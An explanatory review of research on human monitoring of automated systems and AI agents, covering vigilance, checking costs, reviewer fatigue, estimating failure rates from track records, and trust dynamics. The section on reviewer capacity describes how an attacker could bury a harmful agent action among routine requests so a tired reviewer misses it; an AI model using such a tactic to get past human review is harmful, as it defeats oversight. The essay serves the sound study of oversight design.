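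Participants noticed the difference in reliability, rating their trust on a five-point scale at an average of 2.9 for the worse autopilot and 3.8 for the better one. But the researchers found no effect of reliability on how often people thought about unrelated things. Unrelated thoughts became more common over time, rising from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

People's minds seem to have wandered about as much with an autopilot that made a mistake in two out of five manoeuvres as with one that made a mistake in one out of fourteen, even though watching the first is much more useful. This does not fit well with the view that attention simply goes where it is most valuable. But the experiment had only sixteen people, so it could have missed a modest difference. Even the better autopilot was far less reliable than a real one, so we can infer little from the result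 about systems that almost never fail.

The volunteers rated the task's mental demand below 2 out of 5 on average, which seems to contradict the evidence that vigilance is hard work. They may have made the task easier by not watching all the time. When their minds had wandered, they rated the demand lower than when they had been concentrating, and their pupils were smaller, which the researchers take as another sign of disengagement.

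Despite mind wandering, participants stopped most of the system's mistakes, about 87% of the 27 in the less reliable session and 92% of the 5 in the other. (The paper's text attaches these results to the opposite sessions, but the numbers of mistakes fit only this reading.) An orange circle marked each impending collision, so even someone whose mind was wandering had a good chance of noticing it, and a less conspicuous failure would be a harder test.

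### Do people watch less when watching costs more?

According to the break-even rule, a supervisor should need a stronger reason to watch when watching becomes more burdensome. Most of the experiments that put a price on information have used general laboratory tasks with no automated system to supervise. They show how people respond to the price of looking, but participants could not learn a system's reliability and did not have to answer for its failures.

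Morein-Zamir, Shahper and colleagues (2018), in *Free operant observing in humans*, gave people two buttons, only one of which paid out at any time. The active button changed without warning, about every 16 seconds on average. For a small fee, people could press a third button to see which one was active. In one experiment, 60 people in three groups could also lose 50p by pressing the wrong button. The first group paid 5p per check and the second paid 15p, but both checked about eight times a minute. Over ten minutes, the extra 10p per check came to about £8, nearly the whole difference between the groups' average earnings of £16.24 and £8.10.

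The researchers conclude that people were insensitive to the cost, but each person saw only one price and had no other to compare it with. The researchers also didn't calculate how much checking would have been best, and a check that prevents a 50p loss may well be worth 15p.

The third group paid 5p per press but had to press about three times to get an answer, so each answer also cost about 15p. They pressed about 17 times a minute, which gave them fewer than six answers. Needing several presses for each answer seems to have discouraged people more than paying a higher fee for a single press.

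The consequences of a mistake affected checking more than the fee did. In another of the group's experiments, adding penalties for pressing the wrong button raised the typical rate of checking from about four times a minute to nearly ten. In the next session, people still checked more than the comparison group until the last two minutes, when their checking returned to that group's level, even though the researchers had told them the penalties were gone.

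When the same person encounters several different point deductions for checking, they do check less at the higher ones. Lu, Yi and Zhang (2019), in *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, had 104 adults draw up to 20 beads to guess which of two jars they came from. A correct guess earned 10 points, minus 0, 0.1 or 0.4 points for each bead drawn. Participants drew fewer beads as the deduction rose, but they did not adjust enough. They drew too many when each bead took away 0.4 points and too few when it took away 0.1 or nothing.

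For example, suppose one jar is 60% pink and the other 40%, and each bead drawn reduces a 10-point prize by 0.4 points. Guessing after one bead is right 60% of the time and earns 0.6 × 9.6, or 5.76 points on average. Drawing three beads raises the chance of being right to 64.8% but reduces the prize to 8.8 points, so the average falls to 5.70 and the best choice is to draw one. The difference is small, which helps explain how participants could depart from the best strategy and still earn, on average, 94% of what it would have yielded. Even free beads each took time and a key press, so stopping before the twentieth may have been less of a mistake than it seems from the points alone.

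In *The role of the human hippocampus in decision-making under uncertainty*, Attaallah, Petitet and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a hidden circle by touching a screen. Each touch reduced their reward. The 19 healthy participants touched the screen less when the deduction per touch was larger, but when it was high they still made about two touches too many. The 19 patients with a condition that damages the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, made about four too many. Each search lasted 18 seconds regardless of the number of touches, so people could not finish sooner by stopping early.

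Ezer, Fisk and Rogers came closer to real supervision in *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs Within a Human-Decision Aid System* (2008). They varied the cost of checking an imperfect automated aid and found that people relied on it more when checking cost more. Together, these experiments suggest that people adjust their checking to its cost, but less than they should. Supervisors may therefore keep watching too much for a while after the cost of watching rises, and those who have learned to watch very little may be slow to resume when watching becomes easier.

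### When there is too much to review

Unlike people waiting for a rare signal, supervisors who approve an AI agent's actions may receive too many requests to give each one proper attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models this problem for software agents that run commands and edit files. A screening program, called a guard, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold gives the reviewer more actions to check.

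If the reviewer never tired, sending them nearly everything would give the lowest total penalty under the values Turan chose. Turan sets the penalty at 50 units for letting the worst kind of action through and 1 unit for interrupting the reviewer with a safe one. The guard is also too inaccurate on difficult cases to decide safely on its own.

Turan then assumes that reviewing is tiring. The chance that the reviewer correctly judges the ℓ-th request is

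r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests she can handle before her performance starts to fall. With C = 25, she judges the first 25 requests perfectly. By the 45th she catches only 60% of dangerous actions, and from the 65th onwards only 20%. If the guard sends her all 125 actions in Turan's test set, almost half arrive when she is at her worst.

Sending the supervisor fewer requests keeps her more alert for the rest, but the guard will then allow some dangerous actions without asking her. The safest policy balances the dangerous actions the guard allows against those she misses when she is tired.

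| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, fifty routine actions produce 44 requests. The harmful action is then about the 45th request and has a 40% chance of getting through. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer stays fresh until the attacker has added about 100 routine actions. This assumes that the less cautious guard still sends her the harmful action.

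These results about fatigue come entirely from simulation. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions, a language model scored the ambiguous ones, and no human reviewer took part. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. They agreed moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is only indirect evidence of how much people would disagree. Turan says that the advantage of sending fewer requests follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that a study of real reviewers should come next.

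The safest shares in the table are also a poor guide to practice. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous or needed approval, whereas most of what a working agent does is probably routine. The reviewer in the model also never recovers, even after time off. We can be more confident of the general point that if reviewers get substantially worse as requests accumulate, an unnecessary request makes them more likely to miss something later.

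Two experiments with people support choosing carefully which cases to refer, although neither tested Turan's fatigue curve. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants classified targets on a simulated radar screen under time pressure. The system chose which cases to refer to them using one of two policies, both based on the same models of human and machine performance. Teams of people and automation performed better under the policy that also used the data observed for each case.

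Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy they found was to let the AI decide the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. This saves human effort for the cases that need it most, but nobody checks for errors in the AI's confident predictions.

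## What a record of past performance can show

To use the break-even rule, a supervisor has to estimate a system's failure rate from its track record, meaning the successes and failures she has seen or heard about. If the system is reliable, nearly all of these are successes, so she needs to know how much she can infer about the failure rate from a long run of successes.

### Counting clean runs

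Suppose the customer-records agent has made n updates, and the supervisor has checked every one and found no faults. If each update fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − p)^n. A value of p that makes this chance tiny is hard to believe. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is about 3% after 100 clean updates and 0.3% after 1,000.

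She can also work out an expected failure rate if she starts with a prior, which describes what she believed before the first run. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each clean run makes the high rates less likely. After n clean runs, the expected failure rate, which is the average of all possible rates weighted by their probabilities, is 1/(n + 2). After 100 clean updates that is 1 in 102, about a third of the upper bound.

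The break-even failure rate for this agent was 1 in 380. The expected failure rate falls to that level after 378 updates without a failure, and the upper bound does so after about 1,140.

The numbers are far apart because the upper bound is close to the worst failure rate still plausible given the record, while the expected rate averages over good and bad possibilities. After 378 clean updates, a supervisor who began with a uniform prior should still assign a 37% chance to the agent failing more often than once in 380 updates.

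She should use the expected rate to decide whether to watch the next update. The net gain from watching rises linearly with p, so its average depends only on the average of p. If she instead kept watching until the upper bound was low enough, she would spend about 15,000 dollars on another 762 updates. Watching each one would, on average, cost more than it saved, unless what she learned made up the difference.

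The upper bound is better suited to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as abolishing the supervisor's job or installing the agent in every branch of the company at once. If the agent turns out to be unreliable, it may do a lot of damage before anyone can respond. The upper bound also helps a supervisor who has to convince other people because, unlike the expected rate, it doesn't depend on a prior. Under another common prior, the Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1, the expected rate is low enough after 189 clean updates.

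Whether the supervisor can stop watching also depends on what she knows about the possible faults. In the earlier example of a system that would run 100 times, she could stop after five clean runs because she knew that a faulty system would fail half the time, so a fault would probably have shown up by then. Without such knowledge, if she starts with a uniform prior over the failure rate, the expected failure rate after five clean runs is still 1 in 7.

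After a single failure, she needs many more updates. The expected failure rate after n updates becomes 2/(n + 2), so she needs 758 updates in total to bring it down to 1 in 380. The upper bound becomes about 4.7/n, and bringing that down to 1 in 380 takes roughly 1,800 updates.

All these figures depend on the runs being independent. If the agent processes 1,140 updates in 57 batches of twenty, and the updates in a batch always succeed or fail together, she has only 57 observations. The upper bound is then 5.3%.

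### Runs that nobody watched

A log of 1,140 updates with no recorded failure meets the stricter standard only if the supervisor would have noticed every failure. Suppose that failures can be detected only while she is watching, that she watches one update in ten, and that she notices 80% of the failures in the updates she watches. Her log is then equivalent to 1,140 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 91 fully observed updates, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.3%. An agent with that failure rate would have made about 37 faulty updates, and she would have a 5% chance of noticing none of them. If she keeps watching one update in ten, she needs 14,250 updates with no recorded failure to meet the stricter standard.

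Unwatched runs provide some evidence if their failures can be discovered in another way. If customers eventually complain about half of the faulty updates, the 1,026 runs she didn't watch provide as much evidence as another 513 observed runs, and the upper bound falls to about 0.5%. But she has to know roughly what share of faults customers report, and an absence of complaints is no evidence about faults that customers can't see.

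Which runs she watches also matters. If she watches the agent mainly on quiet mornings, when the updates are simple, she learns little from her 91 observations about how it handles difficult ones. She can avoid this by choosing runs at random. If she instead chooses the updates that look risky, the agent will probably seem worse than it is, but that is a safer mistake than overrating it.

A supervisor's own interventions can obscure the record. When she stops an update because something looks wrong, she may never find out whether it would have failed. Her estimate of the failure rate will be too high if she counts all the stopped updates as failures, and too low if she leaves them all out.

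### Updates and new tasks

A new version of a system makes earlier runs weaker evidence, even when the record is long. Suppose a supervisor has watched the agent make 1,140 updates without a failure, and the developer then installs a new version. If there is a 10% chance that the new version has a fault that makes it fail once in 50 updates, the expected failure rate rises from 1 in 1,142 to about 1 in 359, which is high enough to make watching worthwhile again.

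A more capable version of a system is not necessarily more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their measures include how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task, and how much its success rate changes after small alterations, such as rewording an instruction without changing its meaning or reordering the fields that a database returns. An agent that is sensitive to such alterations may fail in conditions that look to a supervisor almost the same as those in its record.

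Rabanser and colleagues also point out that an agent that fails at random can have the same average success rate as one that always fails on particular tasks. In the second case, the supervisor should keep a separate record for each kind of task, because a thousand correct changes of address are weak evidence that the agent will correctly merge two accounts the first time it has to.

### A model of how trust changes

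Few supervisors do these calculations. Researchers have studied how people respond to a track record by asking them to rate their trust in a system repeatedly as they use it.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. The predicted level of trust is

α / (α + β).

Each success adds a weight wˢ to a running total α, and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to a second total β. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as experience accumulates. Predicted trust is the mean of this distribution. Each person has their own starting totals and weights.

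If all four of these numbers are 1, the model is the same as the careful inference with a uniform prior. After n successes, trust is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves an expected failure rate of 1/(n + 2). Other values describe people who start out more hopeful or who give failures extra weight. If a system succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

r × wˢ / [r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ].

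If successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at the system's reliability, r. With the weights Guo and Yang use as an illustration, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a system that is 90% reliable settles at 78%.

The data used to test the model came from 39 people, who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while searching the drones' pictures for threats, but they could see the display for only one task at a time. An automatic detector signalled whether it had found a threat, and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust in the detector after every trial.

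To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang's model used data from the other 38 people, that person's first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Guo and Yang had modified the older models to use only the detector's performance, leaving out information such as when people intervened, so the original versions might have done better. Frequent ratings also helped the new model, whose error rose to 0.085 when it received a rating only every 25 trials.

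Most participants gave failures more weight than successes, and they generally began with a favourable view of the drones. But the model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust swung much more than it predicted, and four reported very low trust almost throughout, so a good record apparently did little to change their minds.

The model also shows why a trust rating can be a poor guide to monitoring. Suppose all four numbers are 1 and a system fails for the first time after 100 successes. Trust falls by only one percentage point, from 99% to 98%, but the expected failure rate nearly doubles, from 1 in 102 to 1 in 52. A supervisor might consider the fall in trust negligible even though the change in the failure rate is large enough to alter her decision.

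### Reactions to single successes and failures

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, examined how each success or failure of an automated aid affects people's trust in it. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and later asked them, in 40 trials, which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from the aid, and answered again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

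| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a comparable success raised it. A careful learner would also show this asymmetry, which researchers call a negativity bias. If she has correctly concluded that an aid is right 80% of the time, she will see about four successes for every failure. Her estimate can stay at 80% only if one failure lowers it as much as four successes raise it. The corresponding ratio is 2.3 for an aid that is right 70% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time, so a ratio of three is not excessive. People reacted in much the same way to all three aids,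 which is harder to justify. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust.

Final ratings offer better evidence that people give failures extra weight. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If these ratings were estimates of the probability that the aid would be right, and had stopped changing, then under the Beta model a failure would have counted for between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. But people may not rate trust as a probability, and someone who gives 57 to an aid that is wrong 30% of the time may mean that it isn't much use.

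The break-even rule already includes the loss from a failure in L. A supervisor who also gives failures extra weight when estimating the failure rate, because of that loss, counts it twice.

The table also shows an outcome bias, meaning that people judged the same mistake more harshly when it led to a bad result. When participants had been right at first and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 if they followed the bad advice and by 3.7 if they ignored it. Participants chose whether to follow the advice, so the two situations may also have differed in other ways, such as how confident they were. Still, supervisors should guard against this bias. One who stops a faulty update before it does any harm should count it as a full failure when she estimates how often the agent fails.

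Yang and colleagues also report what they call a contrast effect. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. An incorrect recommendation lowered trust somewhat more when the participant's first answer had been right, although this difference could easily be due to chance. These reactions may be sensible. When an aid succeeds where a person failed, she learns that it can help her with difficult cases, which she wouldn't learn from a success on an easy case. A failure on an easy case may also indicate a more basic fault.

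### Early and late errors

In the Beta model, the final level of trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, not on their order. That is the right way to treat the record of a system that never changes, but people don't always do so.

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had 60 younger and 60 older adults drive a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. A warning system was supposed to alert them to deer. They could check for themselves by pressing a key to see outside, but they couldn't keep the vehicle on course while doing so. The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each, and the warning system made 11 errors. One group encountered the errors throughout the hour, another only in the first half, and the third only in the second half.

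Trust was lowest in the group with late errors, although the system was right 95.4% of the time for all three groups. This group also gave the lowest estimates of reliability, but only because of the older adults. The younger adults' estimates did not depend on when the errors occurred. Participants looked outside more often when the errors came throughout the hour than when they all came in the first half.

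The low trust after late errors is reasonable. If the failure rate had been constant, the chance of all 11 errors falling in the second half would have been about 1 in 2,600, so a supervisor should have suspected that something had broken. The error rate of about 9% in the second half would then be the best guide to the next event, and the 4.6% for the whole hour would be misleading. By the same reasoning, people who saw all the errors in the first half had reason to think that someone had fixed the system. Sanchez's related explanation is that half an hour without errors had raised people's expectations and made the later errors more of a shock.

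In an earlier experiment by Lee and Moray, which Yang and colleagues describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. After a period of good performance, a pump malfunctioned on the 26th and 40th trials. Trust had been rising slowly, and it fell sharply at each malfunction. Sanchez reports from earlier research that a failure lowers trust much less when it follows other failures. The Beta model predicts this too. With all four numbers set to 1, a failure after ten successes lowers trust by 7 points, while a failure after five successes and five failures lowers it by only 4.

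A single late error is much weaker evidence of change. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI system that labelled 14 images as dangerous or harmless. For some groups the system made no mistake. For others it wrongly flagged one harmless image, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The mistake was serious or minor, and the setting was military security or social-media moderation. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 only once, after the last image.

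Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last. A minor mistake in the same position left it at 3.35. Timing alone mattered much less, with trust averaging 3.01 after a final mistake and 3.11 after an initial one. In the military setting, Freel and colleagues list significant differences between a serious final mistake and either minor mistakes or no mistake. They do not list one between serious final and serious initial mistakes, the comparison that would best isolate the effect of timing. Earlier results also conflict, since a robot's late failures damaged trust most in one study and serious early errors did in another.

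If a system with a constant failure rate makes one mistake in 14 images, there is a 1 in 14 chance that the mistake will be on the last image. A mistake there is weak evidence that the system has changed, so its timing alone doesn't justify a large drop in trust. Severity is a better reason for concern. One participant said the system had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". A supervisor can learn something from a serious mistake about L, the harm a failure causes, even if she learns nothing new about how often failures happen.

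### Reliability that rises or falls

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues changed an aid's reliability during the experiment. Participants had to decide whether an image of blue and orange squares was mostly blue or mostly orange, which was difficult because the split was 51 to 49. The aid recommended an answer each time. For 45 people, its reliability fell from 100% to 50% over 300 trials, dropping ten points after every 50 trials. For 53 others, it rose from 50% to 100% in the same steps.

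Trust eventually fell when the aid got worse. It also fell when the aid got better, and in that case it did not recover even during the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was correct. In a second experiment, 49 people began with an aid that was 70% reliable. Their trust rose as the aid improved and levelled off after it became perfect.

One explanation is that people wrote off the poor aid early. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the research took place, suggests that they then became less and less likely to check how it was doing. Nobody told them whether the aid's recommendations were right, so anyone who stopped checking could not discover the improvement. Supervisors can therefore miss new successes in a bad system they ignore, just as they can miss new failures in a good system's unwatched runs.

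Even people who kept checking had little evidence of how accurate the aid was. Suppose someone who judges the colours independently is right 70% of the time. She will disagree on half the trials with an aid that guesses at random, and on 30% of them with a perfect aid. If the aid improved from guessing to perfect accuracy, she would see only a modest fall in disagreements, and she might well blame the aid for those that remained.

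People's own accuracy rose along with the improving aid's reliability, so they did not ignore it entirely. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured reliance more directly in a similar experiment. Participants answered before and after seeing the aid's recommendation, which showed how often they switched to its answer when it disagreed with theirs. Among the 80 people analysed, trust did not change significantly with either the improving or the deteriorating aid. The share of disagreements in which people switched rose by about two percentage points per block of 50 trials with the improving aid and fell by about three with the deteriorating one. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

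Final accuracy followed the aid's reliability much more clearly. This is limited evidence that people noticed the change, because even someone who switched at a constant rate would become more accurate as the aid's advice improved.

### How much weight to give recent runs

Giving recent runs more weight is reasonable when a system may change without warning, but it limits how much reliability a record can establish. If a supervisor gives each run 2% less weight than the one after it, even a very long record never counts for more than 50 equally weighted runs. The upper bound on the failure rate then cannot fall below about 6%, and the expected rate stays near 2%. She would quickly notice if the customer-records agent got worse, but she could never conclude that it was safe to leave unwatched. For the record to count for 1,140 runs, she would have to reduce the weight by less than 0.1% per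 run.

She can avoid some of this loss when she knows what has changed. She can keep giving full weight to runs since the last update if the tasks have stayed the same, and start a new count when the developer installs a new version or she gives the agent a new kind of task. Unannounced changes are harder to handle, but a cluster of failures like the one in the second half of Sanchez's experiment is a much better reason to disregard the older record than a single recent failure.

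## Whether people who trust a system watch it less

A supervisor who has seen a system succeed many times is thought to trust it more and therefore watch it less. This is plausible, but a good record could also reduce monitoring directly. A supervisor might conclude from the record that the customer-records agent fails less than once in 380 updates, and stop watching for that reason alone. A questionnaire would probably show that she also trusted the agent more, but raising her trust in some other way, such as giving the agent a friendlier voice, might not change how much she watched.

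### What trust is and what it rests on

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. This attitude includes an expectation about what the system will do, but Lee and See consider it ultimately an emotional response, so trust can differ from an estimate of the failure rate.

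Some researchers distinguish trust from behaviour, since an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Others define trust as behaviour that exposes a person to risk. If trust is defined this way or measured by gaze, a link between trust and monitoring would be true by definition.

Lee and See describe three grounds for trust. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended. A supervisor might trust the customer-records agent because it has made 1,000 correct updates, because she knows it checks each change against the original form, or because the developer built it for this kind of database.

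A track record directly shows only the agent's performance, although people infer the other grounds for trust from it. Two supervisors who give the agent the same trust rating may react differently to the same failure because their trust may rest on different grounds. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on only one ground tends to be fragile.

The Beta model illustrates how a large change in the failure rate may barely alter a trust rating. Lee and See define resolution as how much a person's trust changes when a system's capability changes. It is separate from calibration, which is how well that trust matches what the system can do.

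Researchers also measure trust in many ways. Patton (2023) reports in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* found more than 30 measures. According to that review, researchers often write their own questionnaires without validating them, and the questionnaires measure different things. Some cover the system's ability, while others cover a person's general inclination to trust, which matters most before the person has any experience with the system. Results on trust and monitoring may therefore differ partly because the studies measured different attitudes.

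### The pasteurisation plant

There is fairly good evidence that trust generally rises with reliability, though unevenly. The best-known early evidence on whether people monitor a system less when they trust it comes from Muir and Moray (1996), *Trust in automation. Part II*. Operators supervising a simulated pasteurisation plant monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. With a few exceptions, though, trust changed very little with experience. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. A long record without errors may therefore raise trust less than the chain suggests, and a minor flaw may lower it more than it should.

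Patton reports a correlation of −0.41 between trust and monitoring in this research, based on six people. If they count as six independent observations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.92 to +0.60, so the result provides almost no evidence about people in general.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the research, which failed. The attempt appears to be part of the work described in Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Lee repeated the experimental tasks with 12 male students to test a model in which trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability, but dependability best predicted trust throughout. The performance measures Lee compared with trust were the students' scores, their manual control operations and the time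 they left the pump on automatic. The failed replication therefore casts doubt on the account of how trust develops, but provides little evidence on whether trust reduces monitoring.

### Where drivers look

Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016), in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, tested 35 people in a simulated self-driving car. Participants worked on a visually demanding task while an eye tracker recorded how often they checked on the automation. Those who reported more trust tended to check less often. Patton lists correlations with monitoring of −0.25 for general tendency to trust and −0.27 for trust in the particular situation. The second would account for about 7% of the variation in monitoring, but with 35 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.55 to +0.07.

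Hergeth and colleagues also found that people monitored less as their trust rose during the session. This is better evidence than a comparison between people, because lasting differences in personality cannot explain it, though time on task might. In the drone experiment by Gouraud and colleagues, people's minds wandered more as the session went on, and about as much with the autopilot they trusted as with the one they didn't.

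Trust can also rise without a clear change in how much people watch the road. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, followed 45 people over five simulated commutes in a car that steered and controlled its own speed. Drivers had to keep watching the road. Their trust before each drive rose over the five commutes, but they looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout.

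Twenty-three of these drivers received five requests per drive to take over because the automation had reached its limits. They trusted it less than the other 22 did (average ratings of 3.21 and 3.54), but spent about the same share of time looking away from the road. However, looks at the instrument cluster counted as looking away, and the less trusting group looked there more. The cluster showed the automation's status and its takeover requests, so these drivers may have been monitoring the system more closely without watching the road more.

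The car also warned drivers if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty. The warnings may have kept higher trust from leading drivers to look away as much as they otherwise would have. Among drivers who received no takeover requests, single glances away from the road seemed to get longer over the first four drives, although Nkusi and colleagues did not test this trend statistically.

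In other experiments trust and monitoring do change together, but a third factor could have affected each of them separately. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used an automated car in which they could watch YouTube. The first drive was sunny. On the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and participants believed that half their payment depended on how well the drive went. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7, and the share of time spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

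The chain predicts this. But the rain and the swerves made a failure seem more likely, and the money made it more costly, so a driver following the break-even rule would have watched the road more for those reasons alone.

On a third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane. Drivers watched the road more and then returned to the video, but their trust took longer to rebuild. If trust controlled monitoring, they should have kept watching closely until their trust recovered. This is only weak evidence that monitoring did not follow trust, because the comparison is based on about 20 people and one-minute averages of where they looked.

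### How consistent the relation is

Ebinger and colleagues cite three driving studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and two that did not. Patton averaged the correlations that studies reported and got −0.31, which would mean that trust accounts for just under 10% of the variation in monitoring. But that average combines only three correlations, one from Muir and Moray's six operators and two from Hergeth's 35 drivers.

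In an experiment by Pak and colleagues, 45 people could reveal extra information before accepting or rejecting an automated aid's suggestion. Those who trusted the aid more also tended to check more (a correlation of +0.35). Patton excluded this experiment because opening and reading information takes more effort than glancing at a display. The distinction is sensible, but a supervisor who has to open a log file to see what a software agent has done must make much the same effort as Pak's participants.

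Including this experiment reduces Patton's average to −0.14. Weighting the studies by number of participants instead gives an average of about +0.05. The evidence is therefore compatible with a modest tendency for people who trust a system to glance at it less, but it doesn't show that they are less likely to open a log or check a result.

Trust is also a poor guide to whether people depend on automation, that is, use it or follow its advice. Patton found an average correlation of only 0.15 between trust and dependence. A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), reports that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. Designers who see trust rise after an improvement should therefore not assume that people's behaviour has changed as much.

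### Watching a robot or labelling images

Zahedi and colleagues studied how trust relates to monitoring in a task where supervisors had to give up paid work to watch a simulated robot. *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (Zahedi, 2023) describes the experiment in detail. Sixty-two computer science and engineering students supervised the robot for ten rounds. Its tasks included reaching a point on a map and carrying coffee from one room to another.

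At the start of each round, students chose whether to watch the robot or label images. Those who watched saw each step and could stop the robot at any time. At the end of the round, students saw their score and answered four questions about the robot's predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust in it. The researchers converted the answers into a trust score between 0 and 1.

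Students received 10 dollars for taking part, plus one cent per point. A student who watched the robot earned 100 points if it succeeded, earned 50 if she stopped it when it was going wrong, and lost 200 if she let it continue and it failed. A student who labelled images earned 200 points if the robot succeeded, 100 of them for the labelling, and lost 200 if it failed.

Suppose the robot fails with probability p, and a student who watches always stops it in time. On average, watching earns

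100 × (1 − p) + 50 × p = 100 − 50p,

and labelling earns

200 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 200 − 400p.

The two are equal when the failure rate, p, is 100/350, or about 29%. This assumes that a student loses her labelling pay when the robot fails. If she keeps those 100 points, her net loss is 100, and the break-even failure rate rises to 100/250, or 40%. If the probability of detecting a failure were one half, the break-even rates would be 44% and 80%.

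A student who expected the robot to fail in one round out of five would have earned more by labelling images every time. If the robot never failed, ten rounds of labelling would have paid 20 dollars, compared with 10 dollars for watching. Students also had little need to watch the robot to learn how reliable it was, because their score after each round showed whether it had succeeded.

Students who trusted the system more watched it less often. Zahedi reports a correlation of −0.21 after removing five outliers, so trust accounted for about 4% of the variation in whether students watched. The researchers collected 558 observations, nine per student, but the degrees of freedom in their test correspond to about twice that many, so they may have counted each observation twice.

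Correcting this would matter little if the observations were independent, because 553 of them would still make chance an unlikely explanation. But each student made nine choices, which are probably similar. In the extreme case, each student's choices would count as a single observation, leaving only 62, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in ten.

The researchers also fitted two models of the probability that a student would watch. The first divides trust into four levels and estimates a separate probability for each. The table compares these estimates with the choice that would earn more, given the 29% break-even rate, if the trust score were the student's estimate of the robot's chance of success.

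| Trust score | Estimated probability of watching | Choice that would pay more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 67% | Watching |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 63% | Watching |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 57% | Watching up to about 0.71, then labelling |
| 0.75 to 1 | 28% | Labelling |

Watching falls most between the third and fourth levels of trust, close to the point where labelling starts to pay more. Many of the students who stopped watching may have been maximising their pay. Students did not all do this consistently, since even at the lowest level of trust they chose labelling about a third of the time. But some of those students may have expected the robot to succeed more often than their scores suggest, because a trust score that includes faith is not really a probability. Zahedi's description of the experiment does not give the robot's failure rate, so readers cannot tell which students watched too little.

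The second model uses logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the probability of watching:

P(watch) = 1 / (1 + e^−(kT + w)).

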